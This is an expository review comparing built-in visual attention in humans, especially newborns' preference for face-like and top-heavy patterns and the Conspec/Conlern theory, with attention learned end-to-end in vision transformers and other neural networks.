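# Built-in visual attention in humans and attention learned end-to-end in neural networks

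## What attention means in people and in networks

Visual attention is the selection of some visual input for fuller processing at the expense of the rest. People do it constantly, mostly by moving their eyes. Since about 2014, engineers have built neural networks with components called attention, which give some parts of an image more weight than others in working out an answer. Evolution and months of growth in the womb shape a newborn's visual system, and the baby may be predisposed to look at certain things before it has seen anything. A network starts with random parameter values, and the training that teaches it a task also shapes its attention.

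The idea that some human attention is innate is old, but how much is innate is still disputed. In 1908, the psychologist William McDougall described an instinct as an inherited disposition "to perceive, and to pay attention to, objects of a certain class", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Neural networks are relevant because they show what learning can produce without any such disposition. But "attention" refers to different operations in brains and in software, and people often confuse the several meanings of "innate", so both terms need to be defined first.

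### Limited capacity and the fovea

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reviews the many things called attention, from staying alert to picking out one voice at a party, and identifies their common core as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

In vision, part of the limit is in the eye. The fovea, a small area near the centre of the retina, is densely packed with the receptors that give sharp sight, and their density falls towards the retina's edge. The primary visual cortex also devotes a disproportionate share of its area to the middle of the visual field, as Pramod and Deza (2026) explain in *Foveation*. People therefore see fine detail in only one small part of a scene at a time. They see the rest by moving their eyes several times a second, and each pause on one point is called a fixation. Psychologists call these shifts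 of gaze overt attention because they can be observed with an eye tracker.

People can also favour a place without looking at it, which is called covert attention. In the psychologist Michael Posner's classic experiment, a central cue, such as an arrow, shows where a target will probably appear, and might be right on 80% of trials. Observers typically respond faster and more accurately when the target appears at the cued place (Theeuwes, 2018, *Visual Selection*). If they keep their eyes on the centre throughout, the target casts the same image on the retina whether or not the cue was right, so the difference has to arise in later processing. Consistent with this, Lindsay reports that single neurons responding to the attended place typically fire 20–30% more. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives visual input and helps direct the eyes, plays a part in both overt and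 covert attention, and disabling it can impair attention.

Some vision scientists doubt that a capacity limit explains as much as the field has assumed. Finding a T among many Ls is slow, and the traditional explanation is a gate that admits one item at a time. Rosenholtz offers another explanation in *Visual Attention in Crisis*. In Rosenholtz's model, peripheral vision keeps only summary statistics of the image, taken over regions that grow larger with distance from the fovea. Those statistics don't reliably distinguish a cluster of Ls from a cluster with a T in it, so the search is hard even without a gate. A reply, *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), argues that attention has worked well as a loose concept and that fixing on one definition can mislead researchers. This dispute matters less for comparisons with networks, because most of the human evidence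 concerns where people point their eyes, which is a form of selection whatever the explanation for it.

### What guides selection

Theeuwes names three influences on where attention goes next. Physical salience is how much a stimulus stands out from its surroundings, as a red shape does among black ones. Current goals are what the observer is trying to do, such as finding the keys. Selection history is the lasting effect of earlier acts of attention, including the effects of reward, fear and repetition. In this account, all three combine in one priority map of visual space, and attention goes to the highest point on the map. The influences differ in speed. A sudden onset at the edge of vision draws attention in about 100 milliseconds, while a deliberate shift in response to a central cue takes 200 to 300.

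The case for treating history as a separate influence rests on experiments whose results neither salience nor goals can explain. In one, by Theeuwes and Wang, people searched for a shape that differed from the rest, while an irrelevant distractor in a different colour appeared more often in one location than in the others. The distractor captured attention less when it appeared in that location. People also became worse at finding the target there, although most of them had not noticed any pattern. Theeuwes concludes that such habits drive most everyday selection and that truly voluntary control is rare. In *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control*, Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018) accept that history matters but argue that goals often override it, and they doubt that every influence feeds into a single map.

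An innate pull towards some kind of object does not fit clearly into this scheme. Selection history is learned by definition. Salience is closer, since Lindsay attributes it to feature detectors that are probably built into the visual system, but those detectors respond to edges, colour contrast, brightness and motion. A preference for faces over patterns with equal contrast would need something more specific. A useful term for such a preference is attentional prior, meaning a bias in selection that exists before the system has learned from the task or stimulus in question.

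### What "innate" can mean

Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, lists the properties that people usually group under the word "innate". Genes code for the trait, it develops without learning, it turns out much the same in different environments, and, on some views, it is present from birth. A trait can have some of these properties without the others. Normal human skin depends on vitamin C in the diet, so even a universal adaptation can fail to develop in the wrong environment. *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* argues more generally that being caused by genes is neither necessary nor sufficient for being innate.

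Presence at birth is also a poor test of innateness. Beards develop long after birth without being learned, and a trait can be present at birth because of something that happened earlier. *How not to identify innate behaviors* describes a hypothetical chick that learns to peck at red targets from red spots inside its eggshell, which form only if the outside temperature stays within certain limits. There is no clear answer to whether that pecking is innate or acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reviews four attempts to repair the concept of innateness, describes shortcomings in each, and notes that some philosophers would rather drop it.

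A narrower definition of "innate" avoids most of this trouble. In the cases below, a bias is innate if it is present without experience of the relevant kind of stimulus. This definition leaves open whether genes or brain activity before birth produced the bias.

*A critique of pure learning* argues that a good deal must be innate in roughly this sense, because a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves very little time for learning of any kind. This is good evidence that something is in place early, but it doesn't establish any particular bias in attention, and it applies least well to humans, who mature slowly.

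The strongest test for a particular bias is to rear an animal without the stimulus and then present it for the first time. Testing newborns is weaker because a baby a few hours old has already seen faces, and a bias that needs weeks to mature would not show up yet. An animal reared without the stimulus can be tested at any age and still have had no relevant experience. The test also fits Shea's list, on which an innate trait should develop even when experience is impoverished. However, the method removes only the experience that the experimenter thought to remove. Keeping red seeds from the imaginary chick, for example, would not remove the spots in its shell. Negative results are also harder to interpret than positive ones, because an animal that shows no preference after deprivation may never have had one or may have lost it through disuse.

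The same control is easy with a network, because its designers know every image in the training set and can remove all the faces and retrain it from scratch.

### How a network learns to attend

In end-to-end learning, one procedure adjusts all of a network's parameters together to reduce a single training loss. The network takes an image and produces an output, such as a label, and a loss function measures the error as a number. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over very many images. The attention component gets no separate training signal for where to look, so it changes only through these adjustments.

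According to *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), neuroscientists usually study what attention does to early visual areas separately from how the brain generates the signal that guides attention, whereas machine learning makes no such separation. In a network, the part that sets the attention weights and the part that uses them learn from the same error.

The form of attention in most current networks is self-attention, the core of an architecture called the transformer. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, a vector. Self-attention then mixes information between the patches, in these steps:

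1. Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for what a patch is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on.
2. For a given patch, the network multiplies its query with the key of every patch, itself included, to get one score per patch. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query.
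3. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one.
4. The output for that patch is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values of all patches stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so different heads can pick up different kinds of relationship (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026).

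Dividing by √d affects learning. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, gives the usual reason for the division. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. At d = 64, a typical spread in raw scores is 8, and a gap of 8 between two patches would give them weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. After division, the gap is 1 and the ratio is about 2.7 to 1.

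Suppose that three patches have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that a designer adds a fixed bonus of 2 to the third patch, whatever it contains and whatever the network has learned:

| Patch | Score | Weight | Score with bonus | Weight with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.42 |

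The bonus is an attentional prior in the strict sense. Litman proves that adding a fixed amount to a score is the same as multiplying the evidence from queries and keys by a prior probability, as in Bayes' rule. Here the prior would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the network would divide its attention this way if all three learned scores were equal. Ordinary self-attention has no bonus, so its prior is uniform and equal scores produce equal weights. But some transformers subtract a fixed penalty that grows with the distance between two positions, which Litman shows is a prior favouring nearby positions.

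Training changes the scores by a rule simple enough to write down. Call the weights aᵢ, the values vᵢ and the output o, so that o = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Let g be the gradient of the loss at o, meaning the direction in which moving o would raise the loss fastest. Increasing the weight aᵢ alone would change the loss at the rate g·vᵢ. But the weights must add up to one, so raising the score sᵢ increases aᵢ at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and takes aᵢaⱼ from every other patch j. Adding up these effects gives the rate at which the loss changes with the score:

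∂L/∂sᵢ = aᵢ g·(vᵢ − o)

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to each score in one attention head, and Litman derives the same expression another way. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a patch's score rises only when its content would lower the loss more than the current mix does.

The factor aᵢ in front means that the scores of patches with almost no weight change slowly, however useful the patches are. Suppose that only the third of the three patches in the earlier example is helpful, so that g·v is −1 for it and 0 for the others. Without the bonus, the gradient on its score is 0.09 × (−1 + 0.09), or about −0.08. With the bonus it is about −0.24, three times as strong. With a starting score of −5 and no bonus, the gradient would be about −0.0007, more than a hundred times weaker than in the original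 example. So a prior can both shift attention at the start and speed up learning about whatever it favours. If the favoured patch turns out to be useless, the same rule pushes its learned score down, and a learned score of −2 would cancel this bonus.

Training adjusts which kinds of content attract weight in which contexts, because the network doesn't store a score for each patch and the gradient passes back to the matrices that make queries and keys for every patch of every image. Agarwal and colleagues also find a feedback loop: the more weight a query gives to a value, the more that value changes to suit the query, which makes it more useful and raises its weight again. Small early differences could then grow into lasting patterns of attention, although the simulations behind this used small synthetic tasks.

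### What networks have built in

A network's structure favours some solutions over others even when its weights are random. A convolutional network (CNN) uses small filters that each cover only neighbouring pixels, so it has to build larger patterns from local ones. It applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. This makes convolution equivariant to translation, meaning that if the image shifts, the response shifts with it. Vision transformers have to learn this equivariance, and *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) suggests that not having it built in could be why they need so much data.

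Vision transformers have less built in, though more than their description suggests. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) identifies two sources of a preference for nearness. The first is the patches themselves, usually 16 pixels on a side, which group neighbouring pixels before any attention takes place. The second is the code for each patch's position, since some designs use smooth wave functions that give neighbouring patches similar codes. Other designs start from random codes, and training tends to find the layout. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) describes how nearby patches end up with similar codes although nothing in the initial network required it.

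Designers also choose the data and the loss. Pramod and Deza describe what a network learns as a function of its training data, architecture, loss and optimisation method. Training a network to name the objects in photographs lowers its loss when it finds objects, while training without labels favours some regions over others for different reasons. These choices can have a large effect on where a network attends, and they are made by people with their own ideas about what matters in a picture, but they still act through learning. The standard architectural biases favour nearby pixels or the same treatment of every position. None of them concerns content, so none corresponds to the preference for face-like patterns that researchers report in newborn babies.

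### Attention maps and gaze

Researchers visualize a network's attention in two main ways. A map of attention weights overlays the image with the aᵢ from the formula above, or with a similar learned mask. A map of pixel influence shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed, and it works even for a network with no attention component.

Attention weights and maps of pixel influence can disagree. A patch with a weight of 0.67 contributes almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero, and later layers may discard what it does contribute. Lindsay therefore warns against treating attention weights as an explanation of what a network did. Maps of pixel influence are better evidence of what mattered, but there are many methods for making them, and they don't all give the same results.

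Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, measured how much the method of making a network's attention map affects its match with human attention. For 25 images, they collected six kinds of human map, including eye fixations, ratings of how recognisable small pieces of the image were, and accuracy at noticing that a dot had moved. They then compared these with maps from a range of networks. The best network map correlated at 0.71 with the component that the human measures shared, and the worst at about zero. The method of making the map explained 35.9% of the variation in how well networks matched people, the architecture 25.3% and the training set 1.5%. Maps from one family of pixel-influence methods fitted the human data better than the masks that some networks had learned to apply to themselves. Whether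 a network appears to attend like a person therefore depends partly on how its map was made. Agreement among the human measures also varied, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.86.

Both kinds of map differ from gaze. A person's eyes can rest on only one point at a time, and the retina captures the rest of the scene in less detail. Self-attention normally works on an image that is equally sharp everywhere, and as Pramod and Deza stress, it reweights information that the network has already taken in and processed. Because the weights must add up to one, a patch can gain weight only if others lose it, but the network still computes a value for every patch and saves no computation by ignoring some. Lindsay adds that self-attention has no obvious counterpart to top-down goals, and sees it more as a way to encode the input well than as a way to select under limited resources. The nearest human parallel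 is probably covert attention, which also changes processing without changing the input, but a fixation map doesn't record it.

Comparisons with fixations are still informative if the scoring is careful. Langlois and colleagues blurred both maps and correlated them. Another approach is to test whether a map's values distinguish the places where people looked from the places where they didn't. Hayes and Henderson (2021), in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features*, did this with eye movements from 100 people viewing 100 scenes. For each viewer and scene, they took the fixated points and a random sample of points the viewer had not fixated, averaged the map's value in a small window around each, and measured how well that average predicted whether the point had been fixated. The three models they tested, all trained on human fixations, classified 81–83% of locations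 correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map with a bright blob at the centre of every image would predict fixations better than chance without containing any information about the images. Hayes and Henderson accounted for this by including each location's closeness to the centre as a separate predictor. It independently predicted fixation alongside each of the three models. If a network's map is scored without accounting for closeness to the centre, the score may mostly reflect a central bias shared by the map and people's fixations.

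## Newborn babies and face-like patterns

Much of the evidence that people are born with an attentional prior comes from studies of babies a few minutes to a few days old looking at simple drawings of faces and other things. Most researchers accept that newborns tend to turn towards faces, but they disagree about which property of a face attracts them, whether babies learn to look for it after birth, and which part of the brain directs their eyes.

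### The founding experiments

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies saw four moving head shapes: a schematic face, two versions with scrambled features, and a blank. They turned their eyes and heads more to follow the proper face than any of the others. The delivery staff had worn partial face masks, and Goren and colleagues concluded that people may respond to faces without having learned to.

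Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) suggests that this was because it was hard to reconcile with other findings. Other laboratories had found that one-month-olds look equally long at faces and scrambled faces, and that two-month-olds look longer at faces, which is what gradual learning would produce. A preference that is present at birth, absent at one month and present again at two months doesn't look like learning, or like the steady maturing of a single brain system.

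Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the experiment with 24 babies who were on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on its back in an experimenter's lap, under a large protractor. The experimenter held a white, life-sized head shape about 20 cm from the baby's face, waited for the baby to fixate it, and then moved it slowly to one side. She had shuffled the shapes and could see only their identical backs, so she didn't know which one the baby was following. Two observers later scored the videotapes. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48°, the scrambled face through 40° and the blank through 21°. Adding scrambled features to a blank head increased tracking by 19°, and putting them in the right places increased it by another 8°, a reliable but fairly small effect.

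A second experiment, with 41 babies aged 15 to 69 minutes, tested how much of a face a pattern needs for babies to follow it. It added a head with three dark squares for eyes and mouth, and the same head with that arrangement upside down. The babies' eyes followed the detailed face further than the upside-down squares or a face with misplaced features. The result for the upright squares was ambiguous, as babies followed them slightly less far than the detailed face (p = 0.064) but not significantly further than the upside-down squares. Head turns had differed between the patterns in the first experiment but did not in this one.

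Later authors count *Faceness or complexity* (Easterbrook et al., 1999) as a failure to replicate the effect. In the study, 33 babies under two days old saw the same facial features in different arrangements.

Newborns are hard to test. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* that newborns can't follow the calibration eye trackers need, so observers still judge from video whether a baby is looking left or right. Many babies fall asleep, cry or stare at one side. Khan and colleagues could use data from 130 of the 200 newborns they recruited. Older experiments often tested about 15 babies each, and with so few, finding no significant preference is weak evidence that there is none.

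### Conspec and Conlern

To explain the dip at one month, Johnson's group tested older babies with two tasks. In the looking task, the experimenters showed a baby one picture at a time and measured how long it looked. At 5 weeks the babies showed no preference, at 10 weeks they looked longest at the face, and at 19 weeks most of them looked at the face least. In the tracking task, the baby sat on an adult's lap in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn its eyes and head to keep a picture in view. The 5-week-olds followed the face further than any of three alternatives, while the older babies followed all the pictures equally far.

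Babies showed a preference at 5 weeks only in the tracking task, and at 10 weeks only in the looking task. A simple difference in sensitivity between the tasks can't explain this pattern. Morton and Johnson concluded that two separate mechanisms were at work.

Conspec (from "conspecific", a member of the same species) is a device that contains information, not learned from seeing faces, about how the parts of a face are arranged. This information could be very crude. Three dark blobs roughly where two eyes and a mouth would be, on something about the size of a head, might be enough to pick out a parent from the other things in a baby's surroundings. Conlern is whatever system learns what particular faces look like. Morton and Johnson supposed that in humans it is probably an ordinary learning mechanism in the cortex that gets a great deal of practice on faces.

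According to the theory, when a face-like pattern appears towards the edge of a newborn's view, Conspec turns the baby's eyes to it. This happens repeatedly, so the cortex receives many clear views of faces and learns from them. In the second or third month, the cortex takes over control of gaze and inhibits the older pathway. The preference in tracking tasks then fades, while a learned preference appears in looking tasks. By five months the cortex has learned enough that babies find a still, schematic face dull, and they prefer it again only if its features move.

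The emphasis on peripheral vision comes from how newborns follow moving objects. They can't track smoothly. They wait until the object has moved about 10° away and then shift their gaze to it, so their "tracking" is a series of separate acts of orienting. A picture straight ahead would not engage Conspec at all, which is why one-month-olds show no preference for faces in the looking task.

In the simplest version of the theory, Conspec and Conlern have no direct connection inside the brain. Conspec affects learning only by changing what the baby looks at. A built-in bias of this kind would change the learner's data but not the learning rule.

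Later reviews support the general time course. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies with still pictures find a preference in newborns, none between one and three months, and a consistent one after three and a half months. According to the same review, noise from fussy and drowsy babies could hide a preference between one and three months.

### Stimulus energy

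The main rival in 1991 was the sensory hypothesis, which held that newborns look at whatever their immature eyes see best, and that this happens to include faces. Its most exact form, the linear systems model, uses the fact that any picture is a sum of striped waves of light and dark. The amplitude spectrum records how strong each wave is, and the phase spectrum records where its stripes fall. If A(f) is the amplitude at a spatial frequency f, and S(f) is the baby's sensitivity to that frequency, then in the model the baby's preference depends only on the products A(f) × S(f) and not on phase.

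Newborns are most sensitive to spatial frequencies between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per degree and see almost nothing above 2. At a distance of 30 cm, they would see stripes best when each light–dark pair is between about 1 and 2.6 cm wide. The model predicts newborns' preferences among checks, stripes and bull's-eyes well.

In 1987, the psychologist K. A. Kleiner combined the amplitude spectrum of a schematic face with the phase spectrum of a lattice. Because phase carries most of what makes a picture recognisable, the hybrid looks nothing like a face to an adult, but the model predicts that babies will find it as attractive as the face. Kleiner showed the face and the hybrid side by side to babies averaging 1.7 days old, and they looked at the face 69% of the time. Amplitude mattered too, since the babies preferred the hybrid to the plain lattice. Morton and Johnson took the 69% as evidence that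 newborns have some information about the structure of faces, although Kleiner did not draw that conclusion.

A pattern's visual energy can still affect newborns' attention more than its structure does. When Morton and Johnson's group designed a checkerboard to suit newborn vision as well as possible, babies turned towards it much more than towards the schematic face. This is compatible with Conspec, which was never supposed to make faces the most attractive thing a baby could see.

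### Top-heavy and congruent patterns

A schematic face has more elements in its upper half than the same face upside down, a difference that can also exist between patterns that aren't faces. Francesca Simion and colleagues at the University of Padua first showed that newborns respond to this difference in simple geometric patterns. Babies one to four days old saw five black squares inside a square frame and preferred arrangements with most of the squares near the top.

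In *Newborns' Preference for Faces* (2002), Turati, Simion and colleagues then tested top-heaviness separately from resemblance to a face. A baby one to three days old sat about 30 cm from two screens with a flickering red light between them. Once the baby was looking at the light, it went out and a head shape with three black squares appeared on each screen. The pictures stayed on until the baby looked away for more than ten seconds, then swapped sides for a second trial. Two coders who didn't know what was on the screens measured looking time from the video, frame by frame.

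| First pattern | Second pattern | Mean looking time | Babies who looked longer at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares above one, not face-like | The same, upside down | 54 s and 38 s | 13 of 16 |
| Face-like | Two squares above one, not face-like | 41 s and 35 s (not significant) | 9 of 15 |
| Upside-down face pattern in the top half of the head | Upright face pattern in the bottom half | 44 s and 23 s | 12 of 15 |

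In the last comparison, the babies looked nearly twice as long at squares arranged like an upside-down face near the top of the head as at squares arranged like an upright face near the bottom. Turati and colleagues also pointed out that Kleiner's face was strongly top-heavy while the hybrid was almost symmetrical, so a preference for top-heavy patterns might also explain the 69%.

Newborns' preference for top-heavy patterns extends to photographs. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004), in *Can a non-specific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?*, moved the features around in pictures of real faces and found that top-heaviness, not the geometry of the face, explained newborns' preferences. Newborns even prefer a scrambled face with more features in its upper half to an intact face, according to Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing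 in early infancy*. Three months later, after plenty of chance to learn, babies prefer the real face to the top-heavy scramble.

A second general property is congruency, a match between the outline of a pattern and the arrangement of the elements inside it. A face is congruent because the two eyes lie in the wide part of the head and the single mouth in the narrow part. Newborns look longer at congruent triangles and trapezoids than at incongruent ones. In *Congruency as a Nonspecific Perceptual Property Contributing to Newborns' Face Preference*, Macchi Cassia, Valenza and colleagues (2008) found that congruency in patterns unlike faces produced as strong a preference as a face-like arrangement.

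It is less clear why newborns favour top-heavy patterns. Simion's group suggested that newborns see better in the upper part of the visual field, perhaps because the superior colliculus plays a large role in looking upwards. But Turati and colleagues noted that better vision in the lower field could produce the same preference, if babies like patterns that look balanced to them. Because the preference fits both explanations, there is little evidence yet for either.

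These results show that the founding experiments for Conspec cannot establish a face detector, since every upright face in them was also top-heavy, but they don't rule one out. The absence of a preference between two top-heavy patterns came from 15 babies, who looked slightly longer at the face on average. And a top-heavy scramble that babies prefer to a face could, like the checkerboard, attract them more strongly without ruling out a weaker attraction to faces. Turati and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they think a single general bias is a simpler explanation because it also accounts for the results with geometrical patterns, which look nothing like faces.

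### Reversed contrast

A simple preference for patterns with more elements in the upper half should not depend on whether those elements are dark on light or light on dark. In *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) reasoned that a face detector should be sensitive to this difference, because under light from above the eye sockets and mouth are darker than the rest of the face. Eyes are also dark spots on a white ground, so a bias towards eye contact would depend on contrast in the same way.

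The experimenters tested 105 newborns aged between 13 hours and 7 days. When the pattern was black squares on a white head, babies looked longer at the upright version than at the inverted one, as usual. With white squares on a black head, they showed no preference. The bright background might have been drawing the babies' eyes, so the experimenters changed it from white to grey, but the preference did not return. It did return when they put a small black square inside each white one, like an iris. Babies then looked at the upright pattern 17.3 times on average and at the inverted one 12.1 times. With photographs of a woman's face, babies also preferred the upright version only when the areas around the eyes and mouth were darker.

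Simion and Di Giorgio replied that the lack of a preference proves little. Reversing the contrast of a picture shifts the phase of every wave in it by 180°, which might make the pattern harder for a newborn to discern. People also tend to see black regions as objects and white ones as background, so a baby might not have seen the white squares as objects. They asked for tests of whether reversing the contrast also disrupts preferences among patterns that are not faces.

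This reply is only partly convincing. Farroni and colleagues had more evidence than a missing preference, because the normal and reversed conditions differed significantly from each other, and adding the black squares changed the result significantly. But those squares were also dark elements on a light background, with two of them at the top. A bias towards patterns with more dark elements at the top would predict every result with the schematic heads, and it would be much simpler than a template of a face.

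By this point the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Farroni and colleagues argue that a face bias should be judged by whether it gets babies to look at faces in ordinary surroundings, not by how closely it matches an adult's idea of a face. A top-heavy bias that did this without too many false alarms would have the same function as Conspec, and both would be attentional priors. The two sides still disagree about how much information about faces the prior contains, and whether evolution shaped it for finding faces or it is a by-product of immature vision.

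### A model with two eyes

The binocular correlation model extends the linear systems model to a baby with two eyes and uses no information about faces. A newborn combines the images from the two eyes poorly, and the model assumes that the baby prefers whatever produces similar signals at corresponding points on both retinas. A face does this well because its eyes are about as far apart as the baby's own. If the baby's eyes point straight ahead, each faces one of the other person's eyes, so a similar dark patch falls in the same place on both retinas.

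The model's developers tested it on a humanoid robot by placing patterns from earlier newborn experiments in front of the robot's cameras and computing how salient each was. They compared the results with those from a one-eyed version of the model. The two-eyed version reproduced much of the babies' preference for faces. It also predicts their preference for horizontal over vertical stripes, which is unrelated to faces.

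The model does not reproduce the preference for upright over inverted faces, as Reynolds and Roth (2018) note in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. An upside-down face still has two eyes the right distance apart. Reynolds and Roth nevertheless consider it the best model so far, and say that adding a bias towards the upper visual field would probably improve it. But this would reintroduce the top-heavy preference as a separate assumption, so the model would still not explain the difference between upright and inverted faces, the comparison most of the experiments use.

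Adults' eyes are also further apart than babies' eyes, but *Bilateral gain control; an "innate predisposition" for all sorts of things* argues that adults' eyes are large enough targets to make up for some of the difference. It also makes the directly testable prediction that newborns will prefer patterns that match well between the two eyes to patterns with the same contrast that match badly, whether or not either looks like a face.

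### Learning in the first hours and days

All the experiments on top-heaviness and contrast share a weakness, because the babies had already seen people. Turati and colleagues say that the causation could run the opposite way from the one they favour, with babies coming to like top-heavy patterns because they have spent a few days seeing faces, which are top-heavy. Some researchers have therefore tested newly hatched chicks, whose experience is easier to control, as Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) did in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*.

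Newborns learn about faces quickly. Reynolds and Roth describe an experiment in which babies about 45 hours old, who had spent an average of four hours in total with their mother, preferred her face to a stranger's. In another experiment, babies showed this preference only if they had heard their mother speak after birth, which suggests that hearing a voice they knew from the womb helped them learn her face.

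*Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) proposes a different explanation, that babies look at faces because they find people rewarding. If someone smiles when a baby looks at them, the baby would learn to look again.

The best recent evidence for learning comes from Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*. They showed White babies in France, aged two to five days, an adult's face beside a newborn's face. A crude template would respond to both, because both have eyes and a mouth in the right places, but a baby on a maternity ward has mostly seen adults. One group of 21 babies saw White faces the right way up and preferred the adult. The effect was large (Cohen's d = 0.95), meaning that the average preference was almost as big as its standard deviation across babies. A second group of 22 saw Chinese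 faces and showed no preference. A third group of 23 saw the White faces upside down and also showed no preference, which counts against contrast or other simple features of the pictures as the explanation.

Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies preferred what was familiar, and that neither a structural bias nor attraction to the eyes explains the pattern. Their conclusion is persuasive for the choice between adult and newborn faces, because it is hard to think of a built-in reason to prefer adults of one race but not another. However, each group had about 20 babies, so the study could have missed a weaker preference for Chinese adults.

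The experiment provides less evidence about why newborns prefer a face to a scrambled face, because they were never shown that pair. A baby could be born with a crude bias towards faces in general and then learn, within days, which faces to prefer. The two-process theory predicts roughly this, although it did not predict that learning would affect looking so early. The result does show that a preference measured two to five days after birth can't be assumed to be innate without further argument.

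The babies tested within the first hour are therefore the important ones. Morton and Johnson can't rule out very fast learning, but they give several reasons to doubt it. If babies were learning about faces, older ones should show a stronger preference. Among the 41 babies in the second tracking experiment, the correlation between age and preference was −0.20, which is not significantly different from zero. In a later group of 20, tested on their second day, it was −0.50. Learning would also have to carry over from a moving, solid, coloured face to a flat black-and-white drawing, and another laboratory had found no such transfer in newborns with simpler objects. They add that monkeys reared without seeing faces still respond to some facial expressions.

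A partial mask can leave the eyes in view, which weakens the argument from masks, because two eyes may be most of what a newborn needs to track a face. In another of their experiments, Easterbrook and colleagues found that babies tracked a pair of correctly placed eyes as far as a whole face. Even so, nine minutes is very little time to learn anything.

### Before birth

Testing babies before birth would remove the problem, since a fetus has never seen a face. In 2017, Reid and colleagues shone three lights in a triangle through the mother's abdomen in the last third of pregnancy. They used ultrasound to find which way up the fetus was, so they could present the triangle either with two lights above one, like eyes and a mouth, or upside down. On four-dimensional scans, which are moving three-dimensional images, the fetuses moved more towards the face-like triangle.

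Reynolds and Roth welcomed the method but called the study highly exploratory, and wanted validation and replication before anyone drew strong conclusions.

Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, reported a near-replication with a different measure. They also projected face-like and inverted triangles of light into the womb, but used two-dimensional ultrasound to follow the lens of the fetus's eye, which shows up brightly on the scan and moves with the eyeball. They tested at three stages, on average 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. Fetuses moved their eyes more at the two later stages, but they already preferred the face-like triangle at 26 weeks.

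The team also measured brain growth. At 26 weeks, the preference was stronger in fetuses whose thalamic nuclei had grown more. The thalamus relays signals between the senses and the cortex, and its links to the cortex are only just in place at that age. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and it is weak evidence because it is a correlation at one of three ages.

If the result holds up, it is the strongest human evidence for an innate bias. But it does not favour Conspec over rival explanations, because the face-like triangle was also top-heavy. In *At First Sight*, a summary for the International Congress of Infant Studies, the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the face-like triangle with another top-heavy pattern. They cite work on newborns by Buiatti and colleagues (2019) as a sign that the preference is specific to face-like patterns, and leave the prenatal comparison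 to future research.

### The route through the midbrain

Conspec is a claim about both behaviour and anatomy. Morton and Johnson placed it below the cortex because a newborn's cortex is immature and the superior colliculus can already direct the eyes. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) later revised the theory to its current form, in which the route runs from the retina straight to the colliculus and on to two other structures beneath the cortex, the pulvinar and the amygdala. Some behavioural evidence fits this account. In one experiment, newborns preferred face-like patterns only when the patterns were in the outer half of an eye's field of view, which feeds the subcortical route more strongly than the inner half does.

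Researchers can't record from single neurons in healthy human babies, so the direct evidence comes from monkeys. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 605 neurons in two adult macaques. Of these neurons, 216 responded to pictures, and they responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, the kind of pattern that newborns follow.

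The same laboratory then used line drawings with the features either in place or scattered at random. Many neurons responded more strongly and faster to the intact faces, and the population's activity distinguished the two kinds of drawing about 50 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, interpret this as a broadly tuned template for faces. These responses match newborns' preferences only loosely. The neurons responded more strongly to face-like drawings whether upright or inverted, and whether white on black or black on white. Newborns prefer upright patterns, and in Farroni and colleagues' experiments they did so only when the features were dark.

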